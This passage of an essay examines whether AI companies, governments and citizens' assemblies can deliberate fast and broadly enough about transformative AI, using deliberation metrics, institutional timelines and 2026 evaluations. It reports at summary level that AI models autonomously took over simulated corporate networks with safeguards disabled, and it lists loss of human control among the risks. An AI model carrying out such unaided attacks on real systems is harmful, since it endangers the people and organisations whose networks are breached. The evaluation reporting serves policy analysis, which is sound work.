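# Whether Companies, States and Civil Society Can Deliberate About Transformative AI

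## What transformative AI is and what deliberating about it requires

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or larger. The term goes back to Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post in which the grant-making foundation said it planned to prioritize the risks of advanced AI. The foundation meant the comparison literally, as a change on the scale of the one that moved most people in industrial countries off the land. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most readers did not take it that way, perhaps because so many people were already announcing a "fourth industrial revolution".

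"Artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do, while "transformative" describes its effect on the world, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry points out. Nobody can confirm that AI is transforming the world until the change is well under way, so people must deliberate about transformative AI without knowing whether they are facing it. Open Philanthropy offered some more concrete signs, including AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology important enough to cause such a change. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is part of a scientist's work. Decision-makers have to guess how soon AI will be able to do the rest.

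### Who decides now

An institution here means a lasting body or set of rules that determines who may decide what, and how. For AI, the most important decisions are what to train, what to release, what to forbid and how to share the gains. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, decide what to train and, mostly, what to release and to whom. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. It also judged the model against a danger threshold it had written itself. A model counts as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, and OpenAI said before the launch that it could not rule this out. Prohibitions come partly from law and partly from documents that companies write for themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore notes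 in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a small team inside Anthropic, another frontier company, wrote the "constitution" of values and rules for its Claude models with advice from a handful of outside experts. Governments can legislate, tax and buy, and some test models. No single body decides how to share the gains. Companies set prices, employers choose what to do with the labour they save, and legislatures tax what they can.

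### Deliberation and its neighbours

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against several options together, with a real chance that minds and decisions change. Voting, bargaining, lobbying and expert advice can resemble deliberation, but they differ from it. Suppose a company's directors must decide whether to release a model that can break into computer networks. They deliberate when one of them gives a reason, others answer it, and the answer could still change what the company does. If they vote without discussion, they only add up opinions they already hold. If the head of safety drops an objection in exchange for more staff, the two sides have bargained without changing their views of the danger. A trade association that presses for release is lobbying, because it wants to persuade the directors but has no intention of changing its own position. An expert adviser can estimate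 how much the model would help a criminal, but that estimate does not settle how much risk other people should bear for the sake of a better product.

Real meetings mix these things. A citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to mirror a population, listens to experts and interest groups before it deliberates, and may vote at the end. Researchers can still distinguish them. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) describes how the political scientist Holzinger studied nine mediation meetings in 1992 about a waste incinerator in the German district of Neuss. She classified words and phrases as bargaining or arguing and counted each kind.

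Steenbergen and colleagues wanted an instrument that would also work outside negotiations. Their Discourse Quality Index is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument. Coders score every speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not happen, in seven categories. The first three are whether the speaker could talk freely, how complete the reasons are (from none to two or more full justifications), and whether the speaker appeals to the interests of a group or to the common good. Three more cover respect for the groups a policy would help, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. The last category, "constructive politics", covers proposals that might bring the sides together.

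Two of the index's developers tested it on a five-hour debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. They identified 56 speeches that made demands and agreed on 461 of 504 coding judgements (91.5%), though on only 73% of those grading the quality of justification. No speaker complained of an interruption, and some gave full and careful reasons. Yet all 56 speeches scored zero for constructive politics, because every member kept to their initial position. By the definition above, the debate contained very little deliberation.

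Surveys are the other main tool. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers ask participants the same questions about their knowledge and opinions before and after the discussion, and ideally also survey a comparison group that did not attend. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Measuring deliberation* describes another approach, in which organisers ask participants afterwards how good they thought the discussion was. A survey can detect a change of mind that nobody voiced during the discussion, but neither a survey nor the index can show that the change was an improvement. Steenbergen and colleagues state that theorists disagree about whether better discussion produces better policy, and that the link needs separate evidence.

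### Six tests

The definition of deliberation yields six questions that one can put to a company board as readily as to a parliament or an assembly.

1. Options: can the body consider the full range of options, including stopping or changing its own role?
2. Facts: does it have the facts?
3. Dissent: can members disagree without penalty?
4. Representation: does the body represent the people whom the decision affects?
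5. Time: can it finish before the facts change?
6. Effect: does its conclusion alter a decision?

Failures on options usually occur in the remit, before anyone has spoken. If a body is asked how to release a model, someone has already decided that it will be released. A body passes if a member can propose "do not build this" or "someone else should decide this", and the record shows how the others responded. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on public deliberation, applied much the same standard to AI companies' public-input exercises. In a talk summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argued that the companies still set the agenda and often exclude key questions. The Discourse Quality Index is weak here because it takes the agenda as given and scores a compromise that belongs to another agenda lower than one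 that fits the current debate. An observer would do better to collect the proposals that do not fit and find out what happened to them. Some narrowing is harmless. A town jury on facial recognition in schools does not need to debate a worldwide halt to AI, but it must be free to say that the schools should have no such system, or that the town was the wrong body to ask.

A deliberative body can fail on facts in two ways. Its members may not absorb the evidence, which can be detected by testing their knowledge before and after. The evidence may also be incomplete, which those tests will miss because people can score full marks on a one-sided briefing. Detecting this second failure requires asking who chose the witnesses and whether members could demand a document and get it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who analysed deliberative processes from 1986 to 2019 for the OECD, found that organisers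 invited experts to the meetings in 79% of cases, but participants had the right to request information or invite speakers themselves in only 35%. That right matters a good deal for AI because a few private firms hold much of the expertise. It is a clear sign of failure if a body's only source on a model's dangers is the company that wants to sell the model.

Dissent is harder to observe, since people who are afraid to object stay silent. The index helps when people do speak up. Its coders record interruptions and grade whether speakers ignore, disparage, neutrally acknowledge or value each counterargument. But Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left out sincerity, the one element of Habermas's theory that they could not observe, so a meeting of frightened people who politely agree might score fairly well. Better evidence comes from outside the transcript, such as whether the people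 who objected last time kept their jobs, funding and access, and whether the final report prints minority views. An anonymous survey is an easy check, and organisers used one in 67% of the evaluations that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reviewed. If members are much more critical in the survey than they were in the room, the body has failed.

The first check on representation is to compare the members with the affected population. Open invitations tend to bring in people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, which is the main reason assemblies choose members by lot, a method called sortition. Organisers then usually adjust the draw to match the population on gender, age, region and some measure of income or education. Because matching on those traits does not guarantee a spread of opinion, Climate Assembly UK also balanced its members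 by how worried they were about climate change, at some risk of appearing to have arranged the result. Members who are selected may still not be heard equally. A 2009 revision of the index, outlined in the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* entry, measures equality by how often each participant speaks and how many words each one says. With AI, the first difficulty is defining the affected population. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer the technology, and Landemore objected that society appeared in their statement only as a beneficiary. A national assembly would answer part of her objection but would still leave out everyone abroad who will be affected by the same models.

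### The time test in numbers

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, can be used to gauge how fast AI is advancing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model, announced on 7 April, was the first to take over "The Last Ones", a small, weakly defended simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026, 34 weeks after the Anthropic model was announced. Both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, in every run they completed.

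AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range, and AI solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

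Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the limits of the December result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on watch, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The two networks also differ too much to compute a growth rate from them. Still, a committee could have written in April that no model had taken over a hardened AISI network unaided, and that important statement was no longer true by December.

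We can compare that interval with how long three kinds of institution take to act. For statutes, the European Union keeps good records. In the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, a law took 17 months on average if the Parliament and the member states' governments agreed at first reading, and 39 months if it went to a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Most proposals (86%) passed at first reading, according to the Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025).

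British public inquiries, which ministers set up to investigate disasters and scandals, are slower. Those launched since 1990 and now complete took just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*, and the Law Gazette reports a government figure of five years for the current average. Some of the time goes on appointing a chair, agreeing terms of reference, and letting people criticised in the report reply before publication. The shortest inquiry, into one narrow question of ministerial conduct, took 45 days, and the longest took more than 13 years.

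In Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's data, citizens' assemblies and similar bodies chosen by lot meet for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. About half of them needed at least 12 weeks of preparation. With 12 weeks of preparation and meetings spread over the average period, the process takes 18.6 weeks, assuming that recruitment, which takes three to eight weeks or a little longer, happens during the preparation.

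| Procedure | Usual duration | Multiple of the April–December interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly, with preparation | 18.6 weeks | 0.5 |
| EU law, first reading | 17 months | 2.2 |
| UK public inquiry, average since 1990 | just over 3 years | 4.6 |
| EU law, second reading | 39 months | 5.0 |
| UK public inquiry, current government figure | 5 years | 7.7 |

On this one fact, the statute and the inquiry clearly fail and the assembly passes, though less comfortably than the average suggests. The average covers short citizens' juries as well as full assemblies, and Involve, a British charity that sets standards for the field, notes that some assemblies run for six months or longer. With 12 weeks of preparation, a six-month assembly takes about 38 weeks and fails too. More important, an assembly cannot make law. If its recommendations need an EU law, that adds 17 months, and the whole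 process takes about 21 months, or 2.7 intervals.

A second estimate gives a similar result. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI performance on software tasks, estimates that this capability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/4.2 over *m* months, so it would double during an average assembly and increase about seventeenfold while an EU law passes at first reading. The formula gives a factor of 380 for a three-year inquiry, but that extends the trend too far to serve as a forecast. Even an assembly has to deal with capabilities that change while it meets. Between AISI's April report and the results that Help Net Security covered in May, Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones to 6 in 10, and it also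 solved an industrial control range that it had failed to solve in April.

Slow bodies should deliberate about some AI questions too. AI models' ability to break into computer systems changes within months. But whether people want software to decide who gets a loan, or how a country should tax the owners of automated firms, depends on facts and values that change more slowly, and a two-year process may suit such questions well. The time test therefore applies to a question and a body together. To run it, a body lists at the outset the facts on which its conclusion depends, then checks the list again on the day of decision. It passes if none of them has changed enough to alter the conclusion, or if it noticed the change and reopened the matter. It fails if its final report relies on a description of the technology that was accurate only when the work began.

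### Whether the conclusion alters a decision

For the sixth question, the number of recommendations an authority carried out is better evidence than the number it received. British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, by the Institute for Government's count, but that total does not show what ministers did next. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found implementation data for 55 of the more than 280 deliberative processes in their collection. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 cases and none in 11%. These figures are encouraging, but they may overstate how often authorities act, because an authority that ignored its citizens has little reason to keep a record of doing so.

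Even a high rate of implementation can mislead, because an authority that adopts proposals it already favoured will score well although the deliberation changed nothing. To detect this, the decision-maker can state its intentions in writing before the process starts, and these can be compared with what it does afterwards. An advisory body can pass this test. Most of the processes in the OECD collection were advisory, and there is a respectable democratic argument for leaving the final decision to people whom voters can remove. A sponsor should at least reply publicly to each recommendation and give its reasons, and one that only thanks the participants has failed. Chwalisz asked in her talk whether a process that a company commissions about itself can ever amount to oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. The matter would be settled in a given case by evidence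 that the participants' conclusions led the company to take a decision it had not wanted to take.

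## The argument that institutions built for ordinary technologies limit what can be considered

The six tests apply to one body at a time. A more ambitious argument is that most existing institutions will fail some of them on transformative AI, because they were designed for technologies that changed more slowly and fitted more easily into existing law. The version below combines parts of the argument from different writers.

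1. Impact: AI may transform society soon, so the companies, parliaments and agencies that exist today will make the first large decisions about it.
2. Speed: AI changes faster than these institutions can deliberate.
3. Narrowness: their members reason with categories taken from earlier technologies, and so overlook options that deserve consideration.
4. Representation: the people who decide differ from the people who will live with the results, and they leave out options that the absent would have raised.
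5. Reform: the institutions cannot cure these faults through their ordinary procedures before they have to make the main decisions.

If all five premises hold and people don't create new ways to deliberate, society will settle its response to AI without considering some options it should have considered.

Slowness, narrowness and poor representation are separate faults, though writers on AI often treat them as one. A company board can decide in an afternoon but discuss only the launch date. A citizens' assembly can be representative of the country but take its agenda from a sponsor. A legislature can consider every option but finish after events have ruled out half of them. The remedies also conflict, since a small expert agency is quicker than a parliament but less representative, and wide consultation takes time. If the impact and reform premises are true, any one of the three faults is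 enough to establish the conclusion.

### Whether institutions are too slow

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is advancing faster than lawmakers act. He compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, Amodei writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act on anything. He believes policymakers' early actions on AI are at least a year behind. But he sees some value in slowness, because governments have grave powers and should usually hesitate to use them.

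A legislature that acted faster would still face the Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei invokes. The British scholar David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, jobs and laws depend on it and changing course is hard. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be mistaken.

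Anthropic's early policy, as Amodei describes it, followed similar reasoning. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help someone build biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and any serious incidents, such as California's SB 53 in 2025. Legislators could later use this evidence to write precise rules. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety rules, Amodei writes that if a company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Legislatures cannot rewrite such a list as easily as companies can.

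By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that the dangers had arrived. His main evidence was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He now wants binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

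This choice arguably illustrates the constraint the argument describes. An aircraft cannot hurt passengers until somebody flies it, so a regulator who controls entry into service controls most of the danger. But a company can use an AI model internally as soon as training ends, and automated research, one of Amodei's four risks, could begin there before any release. Certification also rests on the assumption that manufacturers will keep building aircraft. An AI regulator modeled on this system would have no occasion to ask whether anyone should build a more capable model, which is the kind of question the test on options is meant to detect.

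Amodei does argue for his analogy. He limits it to "the current stage" and says he would give it up if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and threatened humanity as a whole. In the same essay he discusses taxes, surveillance and geopolitics without referring to aviation. His reason for not regulating ahead of the evidence is also sound as far as it goes, because a rule aimed at the wrong danger wastes effort and misses the right one. That justifies delaying the detailed requirements, but it does not explain why the law should take hold at the moment of release. For that he offers little more than AI's likeness to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful and can kill many people. He did not limit himself to regulation at release permanently, since in later essays he proposed pacing AI development itself.

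Amodei thinks the nuclear-like stage may come "relatively soon". If Congress needs several years to legislate, lawmakers who wait for evidence of that stage before drafting stronger powers will be late again. They could instead pass those powers now, to take effect only after a formal finding that a specified danger has appeared. Amodei asks for "foundations" for a faster response but does not specify such a trigger.

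Some public authorities can already act within a day. Many American states let a governor who declares a disaster suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property, as the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) points out. Legislators wrote these statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. A governor could use these powers against AI. The narrowness premise implies that a category inherited from older dangers will permit too little, but this one permits too much. The example also shows why the speed premise has to be about deliberation, since governments can move quickly but usually do so by skipping debate.

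### The reply from slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology like electricity and the internet, which were powerful and transformative but slow to change how people live. They therefore deny that the pace of AI development is the right measure of how fast society will change. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the making of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the wider changes in organisations that follow. Narayanan's slides of the same title use software as an example. Large language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then begin to make simple apps for themselves, and later society adapts to software that everyone can personalise. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process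 to take decades.

If they are right, the speed premise rests on the wrong comparison. If hospitals need twenty years to reorganise around AI, an EU law that takes 17 months would take up about 7% of that period, even though it looks late against the 34 weeks between AISI's two results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so employers, courts, professional bodies and regulators all get opportunities to shape the outcome. On this view, these institutions would not have to settle everything before the next model comes out.

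Narayanan and Kapoor support this with examples of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay. These examples show a gap between availability and use, but they do not show that the gap always closes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that OpenAI dramatically raised the use of thinking models by releasing GPT-5, which switches to them automatically.

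In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan repeated the forecast that AI's effects will take decades. Mounk recalled a man, now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Failed predictions like this are a good reason to distrust short timetables, but they are weaker evidence about any particular technology. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), makes the related point that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI will behave like earlier technologies later on.

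Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) makes its most important concession on misuse, acknowledging that an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or redesign a hospital. Slow diffusion therefore gives no protection against a criminal with a capable model, and for cyberattacks the interval between models is close to the right timescale after all. For misuse, the paper relies on a different argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and how far society can strengthen its defences, which it calls resilience.

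Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if the government acts on harm it only anticipates, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such measures but want stronger reasons for them. They cite nuclear non-proliferation as a warning, because it has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, where rivals can match the leading models within months. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) reaches a similar view from long experience of environmental politics, in which new risks usually resembled old ones more than either alarmists or their critics admitted.

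None of this justifies doing nothing. The legal review Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and labour displacement. Resilience also depends on governments getting better at ordinary policymaking, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US federal government as sclerotic. Their reply seriously weakens the speed premise for medicine, education and most employment, where organisations have to change before AI can have its full effect, but the premise still holds for misuse.

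### Whether institutions are too narrow

The classic statement of the narrowness premise is *How Institutions Think* (1986), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas. She argued that only individuals think, but that they get their categories from their institutions, including their sense of which things belong together, what deserves remembering and what needs no explanation. In one of her examples, Bordeaux producers classify wine by château and Californian producers by grape, so buyers brought up on the two systems ask different questions about the same bottle. In another, the Nuer of Sudan could name ancestors many generations back because claims to cattle depended on descent, and they forgot the ancestors on whom no claim depended. Douglas also argued that an institution becomes stable when its arrangements seem to match the order of nature, because people then stop noticing that anybody arranged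 them.

If the thesis is right, officials will ask about AI whatever their agency was set up to ask. A product-safety inspector will ask whether a model is defective, and a competition lawyer will ask who dominates the market. Neither job includes asking whether anyone should build the model. The most extreme version of the thesis, that all of a person's thoughts come from institutions, refutes itself, because Douglas could not then have written a book meant to help readers notice that influence. The argument requires only a weaker version, in which an inspector can think of an option that fits no existing category but usually does not raise it, because pursuing it would require a different law, a different budget and another department's agreement.

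*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces this process through AI law. Officials put AI in a familiar category because rules for it already exist, a habit the paper calls the analogy trap. Lawmakers who treat AI as a product check it on its way to market and focus less on who controls the technology before that. Those who treat it as a platform give individuals rights to explanation and redress, which do little about its combined effect on public debate. Those who treat it as critical infrastructure, like nuclear plants or aviation, require tests before deployment and assume that engineers can specify the risks in advance. Amodei's proposal takes this approach. The paper argues that even the comparison with the industrial revolution, which defines transformative AI, limits what governments consider, because those that adopt it concentrate on growth and competitiveness.

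The evidence better supports the claim that institutions treat AI inconsistently than the claim that they cannot consider what is new about it. The EU's AI Act treats AI as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary at different points, and American and Chinese policymakers mix their analogies too. Lawmakers who use three analogies may write conflicting rules, but they probably notice more than lawmakers who use one. The argument's own parallel with cryptocurrency also counts against it. American authorities treat Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity in another branch of law. British courts and regulators went through similar confusion, then recognised cryptoassets as a new form of property. This suggests that an ordinary legal system can create a new category, though it may take years of confusion to do so.

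As a remedy, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", beside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, if they treat its outputs as decisions and if they cannot easily bypass it. The label does not imply that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. Policymakers would then identify who gains or loses five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what counts as knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. They would spread authority across several levels and bodies, as a federal constitution does, and add checks where one actor was gaining too much power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest expiry dates for AI systems that governments adopt in emergencies, independent boards that can revoke permissions, access for workers to data about their own performance,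 and preset conditions that signal when to intervene.

This map would raise questions about power that a product inspector has no reason to ask. But "actor" is another analogy, taken from the way law treats companies and states, and it could encourage people to blame a system when they should blame the company that sold it or the ministry that bought it. The authors accept that their scheme does not settle who is accountable for harm. One of their cases also fits the scheme badly. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic, and it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, ministers abandoned the algorithm and returned to teachers' assessments. By the authors' own criterion the algorithm was hardly an actor, since ministers could override it, and ordinary political pressure was enough to make them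 do so.

Ideas also shape institutions. British policymakers worried about AI's harms and created AISI, while optimism about AI helped persuade the United Arab Emirates to appoint the world's first AI minister, according to Lawfare. Governments that doubt the dangers are imminent have focused on spreading the technology. Each of these governments may consider only a narrow range of options, but an option that officials in one country never discuss may be policy in another. The premise therefore applies most strongly to decisions that a single government or company makes for everyone.

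### Pictures of the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett of Columbia University looks for the source of the narrowness in what AI companies publish, using the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a shared and publicly performed picture of a desirable future reached through technology, which institutions then act on. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to study states, such as South Korea, which planned to use nuclear power for national development. Barkett applies it to companies, which shape such pictures without answering to an electorate.

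The study compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 10,000 words by Amodei. Barkett reads each closely for its wording, its structure and its omissions, relates these to the author's position, and then looks for what the two have in common despite their different styles. Four rhetorical moves appear in both, in Barkett's reading:

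- Self-exemption. The author disowns prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei says that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast a doubled human lifespan and the defeat of most diseases.
- Teleological naturalization. The author presents AI as the place where history was already heading. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age", as though nobody had to decide to fund the last step.
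- Qualified acknowledgment. The author admits a risk and at once absorbs it into an optimistic story. Altman grants that AI will disrupt work, then says he has no fear that people will run out of things to do.
- Implicit indispensability. The author leaves out the company's commercial interests but describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like it.

Barkett argues that other futures go unconsidered as a result. The essays present AI as simply the next stage of history and never mention that it could be developed more slowly or owned by others, so a reader who wants either change finds no counterargument to answer. Barkett would therefore create forums where participants identify the choices that the essays present as facts, and where companies have to argue openly as parties with commercial interests.

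Two essays are a small basis for this, and Barkett has no data on how readers received them, so the paper describes them as attempts to establish an imaginary and leaves open whether they succeeded. Barkett also infers that the companies' shared position produces the moves, since competitors would normally want to sound different. That inference is shaky, because Barkett chose two essays of the same kind, published weeks apart by the heads of similarly placed companies, and did not include a comparable company that avoided the moves. Imitation or a shared wish to please investors could explain much of the similarity, as Barkett partly concedes. The evidence for self-exemption in Altman's essay is particularly thin, because it is a short passage conceding that AI brings risks, which is closer to qualified acknowledgment.

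Amodei's June 2026 essay offers a rough check on the pattern. He names Anthropic repeatedly, says that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and proposes a law that would let officials block Anthropic's own products. Implicit indispensability is hard to find there. But he still describes AI progress as an exponential that policy must catch up with, and he never suggests slowing it down. Barkett found much the same omission in 2024. A proper test would apply the reading to many more essays, including some from other companies, and ask readers which futures they could imagine before and after reading them.

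### Whether talk of superintelligence does the narrowing

Other critics accept that imagination has narrowed but blame the people who talk about transformation. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, makes this case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine Noema. He argues that company leaders warn that AI could destroy humanity even as they race to build it, and so present themselves as the only guardians competent to manage the danger. In his account, the supposed emergency makes public deliberation look like a luxury, while attention moves away from people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs and content moderators who suffer psychological trauma.

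O'Sullivan lists options that he thinks this talk obscures. Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand already run data projects that require collective consent. Unions have negotiated clauses on algorithmic management and begun to build data trusts that workers control. Governments could put computing power under public or cooperative ownership, and citizens' assemblies could have real authority over whether a city uses facial recognition.

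Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also make this complaint in *AI as Social Technology*. They trace current debates to 1990s science fiction, above all Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", a moment when AI suddenly outgrows human intelligence, and call it a scandal that this vision still shapes them. The title of a 2025 article, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, makes the same criticism of the idea of artificial general intelligence.

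O'Sullivan's most persuasive point is about urgency, and it directly affects the speed premise. Repeating that parliaments are too slow may hand the decision to the fastest body available, which will usually be a company. His claim about attention has weaker support. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put its firmest duties on the developers of very large models, but he acknowledges that the order also mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, and that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. These examples show lawmakers dealing with both kinds of problem, and he does not measure what they would have done for workers if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. The line between actual and hypothetical harm has also moved since he wrote in December 2025, before any AI model had taken over a simulated network in AISI's tests. A prediction can also be true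 even if it is useful to the people who make it.

The word "normal" can also steer a discussion. The writer Audrey Watters, in remarks titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), treats the label as a rhetorical choice. Each vocabulary seems to have options that its users rarely consider. People who expect superintelligence tend to neglect labour law, and people who see AI as another electricity have little reason to consider a halt. A body that wants to consider the full range can ask advocates of each view to submit options for the agenda, and then record which ones its members discussed. It can do this without first deciding who is right about AI.

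### Representation and reform

The staff and directors of a frontier company differ from the populations their models affect. Barkett notes that poor people in developing countries figure prominently in both essays as beneficiaries, although they had no part in defining the future the essays offer. O'Sullivan answers the usual objection, that the public lacks expertise, by pointing out that citizens can judge whether the police should use predictive software without understanding how engineers train a neural network.

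The representation premise, however, contains two different claims. The first is that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that transform their lives, even if they would choose exactly what the experts chose. The second is that a more representative body would consider more options. Only the second supports the conclusion about missing options, and neither Barkett nor O'Sullivan offers evidence for it. Elected parliaments have a stronger claim to represent the public than any company does, yet they may still neglect the same options.

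The two sides have moved closer together on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", an aim they share with writers on institutional redesign such as Weyl, Evans and White. They still regard institutions as a source of stability and expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. But they criticise both those who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

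Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, and many commentators end their analysis there. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents regulators from accepting more tests by computer simulation. Amodei makes almost the same proposal in his June essay, where he says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators. Both want the same agencies to change in much the same way, though they disagree about how fast AI will transform society and therefore how long the agencies have to change.

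### Which premises AI progress in 2026 affects

The 2026 results in hacking and mathematics strengthen the impact premise, making a transformation more plausible than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote. But no transformation was visible in the wider economy by the spring. In their May essay, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation.

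How the cyber results affect the speed premise depends on the question. They bear directly on misuse, for the reason Kapoor and Narayanan give, but are much weaker evidence about how quickly schools or insurers will reorganise. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to treat any new breakthrough as evidence against the thesis, which is about diffusion. That could make the thesis very hard to refute, but they do name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

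The evidence on that point is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their tests, and they see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with answers that are easy to check. The successes in mathematics and network attacks were mostly on tasks that are easy to check. Still, those successes weaken another part of the original case. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, reads it as claiming that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. OpenAI's models beat AISI's hardened network the first time the institute used it, so they did not need practice on that network. At least for skills of this kind, AI can advance without waiting for wide deployment.

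The narrowness and representation premises do not depend on AI progress. A better model is not evidence about which categories officials use or who sits on a company's board. Barkett's complaint would stand even if all of Altman's and Amodei's forecasts came true, because it concerns the futures those forecasts left out. Rapid progress does make these faults more serious, since it leaves less time to notice a missing option and reopen the question. The reform premise is different because it concerns what people in institutions do once they see the problem. Amodei reports that policymakers became more willing to act after Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that a shock can speed them up, though it doesn't show that they are deliberating.

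## Whether AI companies can deliberate

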